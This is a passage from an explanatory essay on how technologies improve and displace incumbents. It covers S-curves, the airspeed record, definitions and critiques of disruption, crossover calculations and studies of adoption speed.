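Every technology draws on the same pool of ideas, so Basnet and Magee explain why technologies improve at different rates by multiplying K by A/d. Here d is again the number of components that each component affects, and A describes how performance depends on size. Shrinking the features of a chip by 10% gives about 37% more computations per second in the same volume, because performance varies with the inverse cube of feature size (A = 3). A blast furnace that is 10% larger in each dimension produces only about 10% more per dollar (A = 1), because its capacity grows with its volume and its cost with its surface.

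The evidence for this part is thin. Chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and their values of A differ by a factor of at least three, so differences in d or something else must account for the rest. Basnet and Magee concede that two cases are not a rigorous test and call for at least ten. They also predict that the random shocks to a technology's progress should be proportional to its improvement rate. In Farmer and Lafond's fit to 53 technologies, a tenfold higher rate corresponds to shocks about seven times as large, so shocks increase with the rate, as predicted, but not quite in proportion.

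The exponential also depends on the assumption that every idea gets a chance to combine at each step, which requires inventors to make more attempts as the number of ideas grows. With a fixed number of attempts, the stock of ideas would grow only linearly. Basnet and Magee call this assumption critical and point out that patents, research spending and the number of engineering graduates have all grown roughly exponentially.

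### More researchers for each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much improvement the extra effort bought. They divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at roughly the same proportional rate, so research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Steady exponential growth can therefore depend on a large increase in research effort. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity in other industries, products and firms.

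Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper that put the increase at 25-fold, objects to the word "harder". Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips more than 30 million times as dense. The latest doubling added far more transistors than the first, so it is hardly surprising that it took more people. On this view, economists treat exponential growth as normal mainly because it is easy to write down. The objection to the word is fair, since researchers look less productive if output is measured in doublings but vastly more productive if it is measured in transistors. But anyone who forecasts further doublings has to count in doublings, and each one now takes more researchers.

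If there were 20 to 25 doublings over the period, each took 12–16% more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers now stopped growing and each doubling still took 14% more work than the last, the next five doublings would take about fifteen years instead of ten.

This seems to contradict a finding by Benson and Magee, cited by Basnet and Magee, that a domain's improvement rate doesn't correlate with its number of patents. Benson and Magee concluded that general scientific progress lifts all domains together. But their comparison is between domains, so it doesn't show that chips would have improved as quickly if most of the chip engineers had left. Polyester, for example, may have had as many inventors as some faster-improving field and still have improved more slowly because its problems were harder.

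### Limits and successive S-curves

Improvement in a single technology eventually slows, even with growing effort. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom. Costs have limits too, and *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* notes that some energy forecasters therefore add a minimum cost to Wright's law. Suppose that $20 of a $100 product is raw material that never gets cheaper, while the rest follows the 20% rule. After ten doublings of output, the product costs $29, compared with $11 if the whole price followed the rule, and the next doubling saves only 6%.

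In 1986 the management consultant Richard Foster combined these ideas in an S-curve, which plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. At first, researchers make many mistakes and performance improves little. Once they understand the problem, it rises quickly, and as the technology nears its limits, each further improvement takes more effort. Foster advised firms to watch for this slowdown, because a competitor may already be improving a different technology with a higher limit.

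On a chart of progress against effort, a flat line means that more work would achieve little, but on a chart against time it may only mean that people have stopped working on the problem. A single firm also has difficulty using the curve. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part I*, Clayton Christensen, who later became known for his theory of disruptive innovation, accepts that the curve describes how one technology replaces another across an industry. But he points out that disk drives improved through both better components and new ways of arranging them, so managers had to follow several curves at once.

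A field can keep improving if a new S-curve begins as the old one flattens. *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) describes this as the usual pattern in engineering. The line that touches the tops of these curves is their envelope. If each technology has a ceiling m times as high as the last, and a new one arrives every T years, the envelope grows exponentially at a rate of ln m/T. With ceilings ten times as high and a new technology every ten years, performance doubles about every three years, although no single technology improves exponentially for long. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes Moore's law this way, as growth in distinct phases. Battery energy storage, which Koh and Magee traced through several battery types, also fits this pattern.

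An envelope continues only if somebody invents the next technology in time, and the present technology gives no information about whether that will happen. The idea is also hard to refute, because its defenders can respond to any flattening trend by saying that the next curve has not started yet.

### The airspeed record

The aircraft speed record is an example of an envelope that stopped rising. The table gives official records for crewed aircraft that take off and land under their own power.

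| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed, km/h | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | piston | 41 | |
| 1913 | Deperdussin | piston | 204 | 26% |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | piston | 709 | 6% |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston | 755 | 1% |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | jet | 976 | 4% |
| 1957 | McDonnell F-101A | jet | 1,944 | 6% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | jet | 3,332 | 8% |
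| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | jet | 3,530 | 0.5% |

By the late 1930s, piston-engine aircraft were close to their maximum speed. In 2017, a modified P-51 reached 855 km/h in level flight, only 13% faster than the Me 209 nearly eighty years earlier. Jet engines started a new curve, and the speed record rose more than fourfold in the following decades.

From 1906 to 1965, the air speed record doubled about every nine years. A forecaster who extended that trend to 2026 would have predicted a record of more than 300,000 km/h, about eight times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The record has not been broken since July 1976.

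The speed record stopped rising for economic as well as physical reasons. The X-15, a rocket plane, had already carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and the X-43A, an uncrewed jet, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004, but both had to be launched from another aircraft. Air friction heats an aircraft severely at such speeds, so a practical one is very expensive, and there were few buyers. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s. Only two supersonic airliners, Concorde and the Tupolev Tu-144, ever entered service, and neither is still flying. Engineers could probably have raised the record further if somebody had been willing to pay for it.

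### Steps instead of a single curve

Foster's S-curve was popular with managers long before anyone tested it on many technologies. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested it in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using performance records for 14 technologies in four industries. Many tended to improve in steps rather than along a single S-curve, with long periods of little or no progress followed by sudden jumps.

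A manager who mistakes the first plateau for the end of the S-curve may give up on a technology too early. Gas-discharge lighting, the family that includes fluorescent lamps, stagnated for almost 20 years and then pulled ahead again (Sood and Tellis, *Demystifying Disruption*, 2010). *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turns this pattern of plateaus and renewed improvement into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, and compares it with eight alternatives, including Moore's law.

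These steps are compatible with the smoother exponentials of the previous section. Sood and Tellis followed individual technologies, while Koh and Magee followed whole functions, such as storing energy, and adding many stepped curves together gives a fairly smooth one. The bottlenecks McNerney and colleagues describe would produce such steps. Some steps may also come from how researchers keep records, since the performance of the best product on the market doesn't change until somebody releases a better one, even if laboratories make progress every month.

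### Forecasting with and without a mechanism

Forecasters who know what causes a trend can forecast those causes and often put a limit on them. Suppose a product follows Wright's law, with its unit cost falling 20% each time cumulative production doubles. Manufacturers have made a million units, and the world is unlikely ever to need more than 250 million. That leaves about eight doublings, so the cost will fall to about a sixth of its present level, however steep the recent trend. Faster sales growth would bring the cost to that level sooner but would not lower it further.

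Knowing the mechanism also helps predict a policy's effects, since a production subsidy makes a product cheaper sooner only if Wright's law holds. The best evidence on whether it holds comes from periods when production suddenly jumped or stopped, because Moore's law fits the data equally well when production grows steadily.

Even if Basnet and Magee's model is correct, nobody can use it to calculate when the combinations will run out because, as they admit, there is no independent way to count the basic ideas available at the start.

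A forecaster who doesn't know what drives a trend can only look at how similar trends have turned out. Farmer and Lafond's error bands are based on this kind of comparison for costs, and Lindy's law is a cruder version that applies to any trend. These methods give reasonable odds across many technologies but can be badly wrong about one of them. By 1965 the airspeed trend had lasted 58 years and survived the change from pistons to jets. Lindy's law implied even odds of another 58 years, but the trend was nearly over. Past records showed no sign of this, but a forecaster who had asked airlines and air forces whether they would pay for aircraft twice as fast might have predicted it.

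## Disruption defined as dominant improvement

A dominant improvement is a new technology that is at least as good as the incumbent on every attribute buyers value, including cost, and better on at least one. The incumbent is the product, technology or kind of labour that now does the job. Concorde was not a dominant improvement. It crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of an ordinary airliner, but its tickets cost far more and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land, so airlines kept buying slower aircraft. A technology without such drawbacks is a much greater threat to the incumbent. People who predict that a technology will "disrupt" a market often have a dominant improvement in mind, although Clayton Christensen, who made the word popular, meant something close to the opposite.

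### Every buyer or most buyers

Suppose that a list of scores describes each technology, with higher scores always better, so that price counts as a negative number. A new technology N dominates the incumbent I if

Nᵢ ≥ Iᵢ for every attribute i, and Nᵢ > Iᵢ for at least one

Economists call this Pareto dominance. Buyers don't have to decide how many dollars extra safety is worth, because they give up nothing by switching. They will prefer N whatever their priorities, or be indifferent if they don't care about the attribute that improved. But if N is worse on even one attribute, a buyer who cares enough about that attribute will prefer the incumbent.

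A product can win a market without passing this test. Suppose an office printer costs $200 and scores 7 out of 10 for print quality. The amount buyers would pay for an extra point of quality is spread evenly between $0 and $75. Three rivals then enter the market.

| | Price | Quality | Dominates the old printer? | Buyers who prefer it to the old printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old printer | $200 | 7 | | |
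| Printer A | $190 | 7 | yes | 100% |
| Printer B | $100 | 5 | no | 67% |
| Printer C | $100 | 6 | no | 100% |

Printer B costs $100 less than the old printer but is two points lower in quality, so it appeals to anyone who values a point at less than $50. Printer C costs the same as B but is only one point lower in quality than the old printer. Every buyer in this market prefers C to both the old printer and printer A, although it dominates neither. Only a buyer who valued a point of quality at more than $90 would reject it. Printer A dominates the old printer, but a $10 advantage is unlikely to make anyone replace a working machine.

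Buyers can also stop benefiting from an improvement past some point. A typist gains nothing from processor speed she can't notice, so a slower, cheaper processor may be no worse on anything she values. An analyst who compared only the specifications would wrongly conclude that the cheaper processor was not a dominant improvement for typists.

### Cost, quality or both

Definitions of this kind differ on whether the new technology must be better on both cost and quality. The economist Joseph Schumpeter required only one. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, quote his 1942 description of innovations that "command a decisive cost or quality advantage" and threaten existing firms' survival as well as their profits. They also cite a 1998 study that quantified such "game changers" as offering a potential five- to tenfold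 improvement in performance and a 30–50% cut in cost.

Park and Magee doubt that sudden jumps of this size appear in performance records. A technology that improves by 40% a year becomes more than five times as good in five years, so a few missing years of data can make ordinary progress look like a jump. Sood and Tellis did find jumps in individual technologies, but even in those cases a decisive advantage may have built up gradually.

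In *Big-Bang Disruption*, Downes and Nunes (2014) require the new product to beat incumbents on both price and quality from the start, after which it spreads quickly through every group of customers. This adds a timing condition to dominant improvement. Trabucchi, Talenti and Buganza (2019), in *How do Big Bang Disruptors look like?*, explain how this changes the usual model of adoption, in which five groups of buyers take up a product one after another. Downes and Nunes recognise only two groups, a few trial users and then nearly everyone else, and call the resulting sales curve a shark fin.

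The research organisation RethinkX, co-founded by the technology forecaster Tony Seba, has the broadest definition. In RethinkX's *Towards a Practical Theory of Technology Disruption*, disruption occurs when improvements in cost or capability enable a new product to outcompete the incumbent. It may come from below, with a cheaper but worse product, or from above, with a better but more expensive one, such as the LED bulb. RethinkX borrows the name "Big Bang" for disruption by a product that is better, faster and cheaper on the day of its launch, which is the only kind where the new product is dominant from the start.

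RethinkX has documented more than a thousand disruptions. But a product counts as a disruption only if it outcompetes existing ones, so the list contains only products that succeeded. It cannot show how often a cheaper or more capable product fails.

Rosenstand, Gertsen and Vesti (2018), in *A definition and a conceptual framework of digital disruption*, go further and make exponential improvement part of the definition. They define digital disruption as entrants with fewer resources beating incumbents by using digital technology whose performance per dollar grows exponentially. Under this definition, digital disruptions can't be used as evidence that exponential improvement leads to disruption, because only cases with exponential improvement count.

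### Arrow's drastic innovation

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a more exact criterion for inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. Such an invention is drastic if the price the inventor would charge as a monopolist is no higher than the cost of making the product with the old technology.

Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold. The old technology costs 60 a unit, and competition keeps its price at 60. The inventor can make the same product for c. A monopolist's profit is (P − c)(100 − P), which is highest at

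P = (100 + c)/2

The invention is drastic if (100 + c)/2 ≤ 60, which means c ≤ 20. The inventor has to cut the cost by at least two-thirds.

| New cost | Price a monopolist would choose | Price the inventor can charge | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| 40 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 800 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 |

The old technology loses the whole market in every row, since the inventor can always charge slightly less than 60. But with a cost of 40, the inventor cannot charge the monopoly price of 70, because the old producers would come back. Buyers pay almost the same price as before, and the inventor keeps the savings. Buyers get a noticeably lower price only when the new cost is below 20.

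Buyers respond to the price, which depends on competition as well as the technology. A technology can therefore be far cheaper to run without being a much better offer to buyers. Anyone who lists cost among the attributes has to specify whose cost it is.

### Christensen's disruption from below

Christensen began by studying the makers of computer disk drives, as *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) recounts. When an innovation improved the capacity or recording density that customers already valued, established firms usually led the way and kept their position. When it instead offered a new mix of attributes, such as a smaller, lighter and more rugged drive, new firms led and the established ones often failed.

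He called the first kind of innovation sustaining and the second disruptive. A disruptive product is at first worse than the incumbent's on the accepted measures of performance, but cheaper, smaller or more convenient. It may enter at the low end of a market, as small steel mills did, or create a new market among people who previously bought no such product. Sony, for example, sold transistor radios to teenagers in the 1950s, while RCA tried to use transistors in the markets it already served with vacuum tubes.

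Most dominant improvements are sustaining innovations in Christensen's terms, because they are better on the measures that mainstream customers already care about. He would expect established firms to benefit from them. The old technology may still disappear, because he was asking which firms survive, while dominance concerns only which product buyers prefer. The same innovation can be sustaining for one firm and disruptive for another. For example, the internet helped catalogue retailers do what they already did, but shops could not use it to lower their costs in the same way.

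Christensen and colleagues give three reasons why capable firms fail to respond. Middle managers favour projects with large, identifiable markets. Firms also depend on their existing customers for revenue, and those customers do not want the inferior product. The third reason comes from mathematical models by Ron Adner and co-authors. As the new product improves, it appeals to customers higher up the market. The entrant pursues them because they are profitable, while the incumbent makes more profit by retreating to its most demanding customers than by competing for those who pay least.

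Christensen thought incumbents create an opening for entrants by overshooting, which means improving their products faster than customers can use the improvements. A customer who already has more performance than she needs loses little by choosing a cheaper product that performs less well.

But the entrant can take over the main market only if its product improves until mainstream buyers prefer it. The two definitions can therefore describe different stages of the same product. In Rosenstand and colleagues' example, Netflix began by posting DVDs to subscribers in 1997. This was slower than going to a Blockbuster shop, but some customers were willing to wait in order to get unusual films and avoid late fees. Netflix added streaming in 2007, and once households had fast internet connections, streaming was quicker than going to the shop. How soon such a product becomes dominant depends on how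 fast the entrant's and incumbents' products improve.

### Cameras, navigation apps and Uber

The two definitions give different verdicts on some well-known products.

| New product and incumbent | Dominant improvement? | Disruptive in Christensen's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital cameras and film cameras | Not at first, later for most buyers | Yes |
| Navigation apps and satnav devices | Nearly, for drivers who already owned a smartphone | Not if the apps were better from the start |
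| Uber and taxis | For many passengers | No |

Early digital cameras cost more than film cameras and took coarser pictures, but they needed no film and showed the picture immediately. Because of these trade-offs, they were not a dominant improvement. In Christensen's account, they fit new-market disruption better than low-end disruption. Later models matched film on sharpness for most purposes, although some photographers still prefer how film looks.

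Kodak's history shows that a firm can fail even when the technology it sells succeeds. The management professor Andrew King points out in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) that Kodak was for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market. It still went bankrupt, because digital photography had narrow margins and no equivalent of repeat film sales. Its rival Fujifilm survived by using its knowledge of chemicals to make other products, such as coatings for flat screens, and digital cameras became only about 5% of its business.

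Downes and Nunes' main example is the free navigation app, which came with a smartphone and took customers from TomTom, Garmin and Magellan. It cost nothing extra, but only for people who already owned the phone. Early apps tended to need a mobile connection and had smaller screens than many dedicated devices, so a driver in a remote area had good reason to keep the dedicated device. Whether the apps count as disruptive under either definition depends on how much weight these drawbacks are given. If the drawbacks were trivial, Christensen would have expected the device makers to do well with this kind of innovation, but the device makers did not. If the drawbacks mattered, the apps look like a free, inferior product entering the market from below.

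The disagreement is clearest over Uber. According to Fortune (2015), Christensen denied that Uber was disruptive because it went after people who already used taxis and its service was not particularly low-end. In *Is Uber disruptive?*, the economist Joshua Gans quotes Christensen and his co-authors describing Uber as "a better, less-expensive solution to a widespread customer need". That is almost the definition of a dominant improvement, yet they use it as part of their argument that Uber is not disruptive. Downes and Nunes, by contrast, include Uber among their big-bang disruptors.

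Uber did not dominate taxis for every passenger. Someone without a smartphone could not use it, and its fares could rise steeply when demand was high. The company also ran at an operating loss for years, so its fares did not cover the full cost of the service. A product can dominate on price while investors subsidize it, even if the underlying technology is no cheaper.

### Testing Christensen on his own examples

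King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's account in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took all 77 examples from his first two books on the subject and interviewed about 80 experts, most of them academics. The experts answered questions about four elements of the theory, and the interviewers mentioned disruption only at the end.

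| Element | Cases that had it | Cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond but failed to | 47 | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | 29 (38%) |
| All four | 7 | 70 (91%) |

Floundering meant losing a substantial share of the market. Seven matches are few, given that Christensen chose the cases to illustrate the theory. If the four elements had occurred independently, between four and five of the 77 cases would have had all four by chance.

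The details suggest other causes. Large meatpacking plants replaced local butchers who had used the same tools for decades, so the butchers had not overshot their customers' needs. Computer animation replaced hand animation because drawing by hand was too expensive. Sawmills could hardly have become plastics manufacturers. King and Baatartogtokh found that new economies of scale contributed to at least 40% of cases. In at least 30%, there were so many new firms that some were likely to find the best business model before the incumbents did.

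In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objects that the theory has more than four elements, that over 40 articles had already tested it, and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. With roughly one expert per case, individual verdicts are unreliable, but random mistakes cannot explain why so few cases matched. Even if all 77 cases had fitted the theory and the experts had judged each element correctly only 80% of the time, about 32 cases would still have shown all four elements. Adding more elements to the test could not have increased the number of matches.

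A more serious problem is that the experts may have understood overshooting differently from Christensen. When asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, one doctor asked whether that would mean "too little risk of death". Nobody wants a more dangerous operation, but patients may accept a slightly less thorough one that heals faster and costs less. Christensen's argument requires only that customers will not pay much for further improvement. Some of the 60 negative answers might change if the question were about willingness to pay.

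Christensen and colleagues cite more favourable tests. Predictions from a 2004 book were correct in four of six industries. Michael Raynor, who wrote a book with Christensen, used the theory to predict which of 48 ventures inside Intel would survive, and did significantly better than chance. Business students who tried the same task with disguised business plans did no better than the overall survival rate of about 10%, but improved after a short lesson in the theory. Christensen and colleagues admit that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of disruption. King suggests that the Intel result may show only that a firm does better in markets it already knows.

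### Lepore's critique

In June 2014 Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked the theory in *The New Yorker*. She questioned Christensen's evidence, starting with his decision to count a disk-drive maker as successful if its revenue reached $50 million in any single year, whatever happened afterwards. She noted that the divisions leading the disk-drive industry in 2014 had also led it in the 1980s, that the supposed disruptor Kmart later declined, and that US Steel was still the largest American steelmaker. She also objected to the logic, complaining in a passage reprinted by Longreads that if an established company fails, people say it failed because it did not disrupt, and if it succeeds, they say it has not failed yet.

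Raynor, in *Of waves and ripples*, replies that any definition of business success is arbitrary, because every company fails eventually, and that Lepore never showed that a different threshold would change the findings. Kmart grew for decades at the expense of department stores before it declined. On steel, he compares US Steel with Nucor, which began with cheap reinforcing bars made in small mills. In 1966 US Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor $21 million. By 2012 both had about $19 billion, so Nucor had grown about 16% a year and US Steel about 3%.

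The comparison answers Lepore's point about size, but it does not show that disruption from below was the cause. King and Baatartogtokh's experts blamed much of the trouble in American steel on pension and health-care promises the old firms had made while protected by trade barriers. A new firm without these obligations would have had an advantage in any part of the market.

Will Oremus of *Slate*, quoted in EdSurge (2014), thought both sides had picked convenient examples. In Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, Ben Thompson credits Gans with distinguishing between using disruption to describe past events and using it to predict future ones. Raynor's defence of Kmart and Nucor works well as description, but more success stories cannot answer Lepore's complaint about circular arguments, which concerns prediction.

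### From dominance to displacement

The same complaint applies to dominance if people list the attributes after they know which product won. King and Baatartogtokh describe the operating system of Apple's Macintosh as superior to Microsoft's DOS, yet it never won a large share of the market, because buyers had chosen DOS expecting others to do the same. DOS was better on a further attribute, compatibility with other people's computers, so the Macintosh was not dominant after all. But somebody who adds an attribute whenever a better product loses will never find a counterexample. Dominance explains displacement only if the attributes are listed first. It then predicts that buyers who are free to choose will move to the new product, which could turn out to be false.

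Switching costs are a common reason for such a prediction to fail. A program that saves an office $100 a year is a poor purchase if retraining the staff costs $250 and the office will replace the program in two years. It may still dominate for new offices, which have to train their staff anyway. In the Arrow example, suppose buyers lose the equivalent of 5 a unit by switching. The inventor must then charge 55 instead of 60, and a technology that costs 57 cannot enter the market, although it is cheaper than the old one. Switching costs are most likely to block small improvements, which the definition of dominance does not distinguish from large ones.

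New products often need complements, which are other goods or services they depend on to work well. Centralised meatpacking was cheaper than local slaughter only once railways and ice-cooled wagons could carry the meat to distant cities. Streaming needed broadband. Until the complement arrives, a product performs better in the laboratory than it does for the buyer, and only its performance for the buyer belongs on the list. Progress can therefore look sudden to buyers when the technology has improved steadily for years.

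Regulators may also restrict the choice. The American Bar Association limits how much online teaching a law school can offer without losing its accreditation, and until 1978 American airlines were not free to compete on price. A cheaper service has little effect on a market if the rules prevent companies from offering it or charging less for it.

An incumbent can also disappear while many of its customers still prefer it. Suppose a bookshop has 100 customers who each bring in $1,000 a year above the cost of the books, and it pays $80,000 a year in rent and wages. If 25 of them move to an online seller, the shop closes, although the other 75 were content to stay. One of King and Baatartogtokh's experts said that the bookshop chain Borders could not cover its fixed costs once Amazon began to take its customers. RethinkX gives a similar example from whaling. Whalers relied on selling oil and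 whalebone together, so when kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, the supply of whalebone shrank too, even though kerosene was no substitute for it.

Dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for displacement, but it is a good reason to expect displacement if the advantage is large, the complements exist and buyers are free to switch. It is a weaker guide to which companies will suffer. Computer animation displaced hand-drawn animation, but Disney, which was famous for its hand-drawn films, worked with the computer animation studio Pixar and later bought it.

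Both definitions also leave out how fast the incumbent is improving. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound, being cheaper and simpler, would disrupt X-ray imaging. Ultrasound got better, but so did X-ray tomography, and magnetic resonance imaging then improved on both. By 2015, according to the head of medical imaging at a large American hospital, there was "no chance" that ultrasound would displace radiation imaging in the foreseeable future.

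## When a faster-improving technology overtakes an incumbent

An entrant that starts behind, as ultrasound did, can catch up only if it improves faster than the incumbent. The time it needs depends on the size of the gap and the difference between their rates of improvement.

### The crossover formula

Suppose the incumbent is G times as good as the entrant on some attribute, and both improve exponentially, at continuous rates k_old and k_new. If the entrant's performance starts at 1, the two are level when

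e^(k_new·t) = G·e^(k_old·t)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the crossover time:

t = ln G/(k_new − k_old)

An entrant that starts ten times worse than the incumbent and improves at a continuous rate of 40% a year, against the incumbent's 5%, catches up after ln(10)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 6.6 years. At 30% a year, it takes 9.2 years. If 40% and 5% were instead annual gains, the continuous rates would be 0.336 and 0.049, and catching up would take 8.0 years.

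The time an entrant takes to catch up grows with the logarithm of the initial gap, so an entrant that starts a hundred times worse needs twice as long as one that starts ten times worse. The difference in improvement rates matters more, especially when it is small. If the entrant improves by 10% a year and the incumbent by 5%, closing a tenfold gap takes 46 years. If the entrant improves by 8% instead, it takes 77 years.

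Neither rate is steady, so the crossover date is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond use their forecast bands to estimate the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another in a given year. Suppose a product has the average rate of improvement and the volatility they measured for solar modules, and starts at twice the price of a rival whose price never changes. The formula puts the crossover at 6.9 years. With their error formula, the chance that the product is cheaper is 13% after three years, 66% after ten and 87% after twenty.

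### The last attribute

Dominance requires the entrant to match the incumbent on every attribute buyers value, so it begins only at the last crossover, when the entrant catches up on the final attribute. If the entrant never catches up on one of them, it never becomes dominant. The table uses invented figures for a new type of battery.

| Attribute | Times worse at the start | Entrant's rate | Incumbent's rate | Crossover |
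|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging speed | 10 | 40% | 5% | 6.6 years |
| Energy per dollar | 4 | 20% | 3% | 8.2 years |
| Lifetime | 1.5 | 4% | 2% | 20 years |
| Performance in the cold | 1.2 | 1% | 1% | never |

The new battery starts furthest behind on charging speed but catches up on that first. If nobody used these batteries in the cold, the new one would become a dominant improvement in year 20, when its lifetime matched the incumbent's. Most buyers would probably have switched long before then, since many people would accept a slightly shorter life for much faster charging. From the last crossover on, no buyer has a reason to prefer the incumbent, but most buyers may have stopped preferring it much earlier.

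According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, a technology improves at about the same rate whichever measure of its productivity researchers choose. If so, a faster-improving technology would overtake the incumbent last on the attribute where it started furthest behind. But these measures are mostly ratios of the same useful output to different constraints, such as watts per dollar and watts per kilogram. Attributes like safety or noise need not improve at the same rate.

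### Ceilings, plateaus and faster incumbents

An entrant on an S-curve may never overtake the incumbent. This could happen in the first example, where the entrant starts at 1 and the incumbent starts at 10 and grows at 5% a year, if the entrant instead followed a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 40%.

| Entrant's ceiling | Crossover |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 7.0 years |
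| 30 | 8.5 years, but the incumbent leads again from year 22 |
| 20 | never |

An entrant with a ceiling of 20, twice the incumbent's starting performance, never overtakes the incumbent. It comes within about 5% of the incumbent's performance in year 12, then falls further behind. For the first few years, a forecaster would have trouble telling this entrant from the one with a ceiling of 100.

Some entrants stop improving for a while and then resume. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, presents eleven data series with 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20. The group identified these periods by eye and was looking for examples of plateaus, so the average is only a rough guide. In the 40% against 5% example, a five-year plateau before the crossover delays the crossover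 by 5.7 years, because the incumbent keeps improving during the plateau.

The effect is similar if the incumbent starts improving faster. If its rate of improvement rises from 5% to 20% after three years, the entrant takes 9.3 years to catch up instead of 6.6. If the rate rises to 40%, the entrant never catches up. Competition from the entrant may cause this speedup by giving the incumbent's makers a reason to spend more on research.

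### Do faster improvers win?

Guo and colleagues, from Christopher Magee's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expect a technology that improves much faster than its rivals to dominate its market almost always, and perhaps "even shortly", because improvement rates are fairly consistent over time. If the rates are consistent, the faster improver must eventually overtake its rivals on the measured attribute, but this can take a long time. At 5% a year against 3%, closing a tenfold gap takes 115 years. They made the claim in a study of drug patents, to explain why improvement rates are worth estimating, and did not test it on any market.

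The group's patent research could help forecasters estimate improvement rates before a crossover. Benson and Magee report that their patent measure appears to predict these rates more than ten years ahead. But the estimates would need to be accurate, because a forecaster who estimated the entrant's rate at 40% when it was 30% would expect the crossover 2.6 years too early.

Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, tested the more modest claim that products spread faster if their technology improves faster. They matched 18 products sold in the United States, from the automobile to the DVD player, with the improvement rate of each product's core technology, such as the electric motor for refrigerators. They then measured how many percentage points of its potential market each product gained per year, from launch to 10%,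 from 10% to 30% and from 30% to 50%.

Products with faster-improving technology spread faster, mainly at the start. The correlation between rate of improvement and speed of spread was 0.53 up to 10% of the market and 0.34 between 30% and 50%. In the regressions, a product whose technology improved ten percentage points faster reached 10% of its market at about 1.4 times the speed, or 1.2 times after Woo and Magee allowed for price and type of buyer. Between 30% and 50%, the effect was not statistically significant.

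The 18 products provide less evidence than their number suggests, because five of them are home appliances that share the electric motor's improvement rate. The fastest-improving technologies also tend to be recent, and the regressions do not control for launch date, so the result may partly reflect richer households or other changes that helped later products spread. Every product in the sample eventually reached more than half of its market, so the study cannot show how often fast-improving technologies fail.

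Woo and Magee's figures also show how loosely adoption follows improvement. The table converts their adoption speeds into years.

| Product | Yearly improvement of core technology | Years from launch to 10% of the market | Years from launch to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD player | 27% | 3 | 7 |
| CT scanner | 37% | 4 | 15 |
| Refrigerator | 3% | 13 | 24 |
| MRI scanner | 48% | 9 | 24 |
| Tractor | 3% | 25 | 48 |
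| Dishwasher | 3% | 50 | 85 |

MRI scanners improved sixteen times as fast as electric motors, yet took as long to reach half of hospitals as refrigerators did to reach half of households. Refrigerators and dishwashers both relied on electric motors, but dishwashers took more than three times as long to reach that share. A better motor does little to change whether a family wants a dishwasher. Rapid improvement can even slow adoption, because buyers who expect a much better model next year may wait. Woo and Magee mention this argument but could not test it with their data.

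They also asked whether adoption slows because the technology stops improving. They found no consistent difference between the average improvement rate up to the point where a product reached 50% of its market and the rate up to 10%. The rate up to 50% was lower for ten products and higher for the other eight. They conclude that adoption slows because the market fills up. The comparison is weak because the longer period includes the shorter one, but it does suggest that slowing sales growth is poor evidence that the technology is improving more slowly.

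### Jumps in the record

An entrant could also overtake the incumbent in a single jump, but Park and Magee argue that nobody has reliably demonstrated one, and they attribute apparent jumps to missing data. In 1997, for example, IBM introduced a disk drive with a new kind of read head, based on a discovery that later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The older heads could handle up to 3.3 gigabits per square inch and the new ones more than 10. But magnetic storage was already improving by about 35% a year, so a threefold gain was only about three years' normal progress. The growth rate did rise in the mid-1990s, so a forecast based on the earlier trend would have predicted that a rival technology would overtake magnetic storage too early.

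Park and Magee therefore looked for breakthroughs in patents instead of performance, and used a simulation to choose among five measures for finding them. They generated artificial networks of 600 to 30,000 patents citing one another over 30 years. They then merged two separate networks and planted a patent that was the first to combine ideas from both and that strongly influenced later patents. The best measure combined a patent's lasting influence with the number of separate lines of research that met in it. It ranked the planted patent among the top three in 96–99% of runs.

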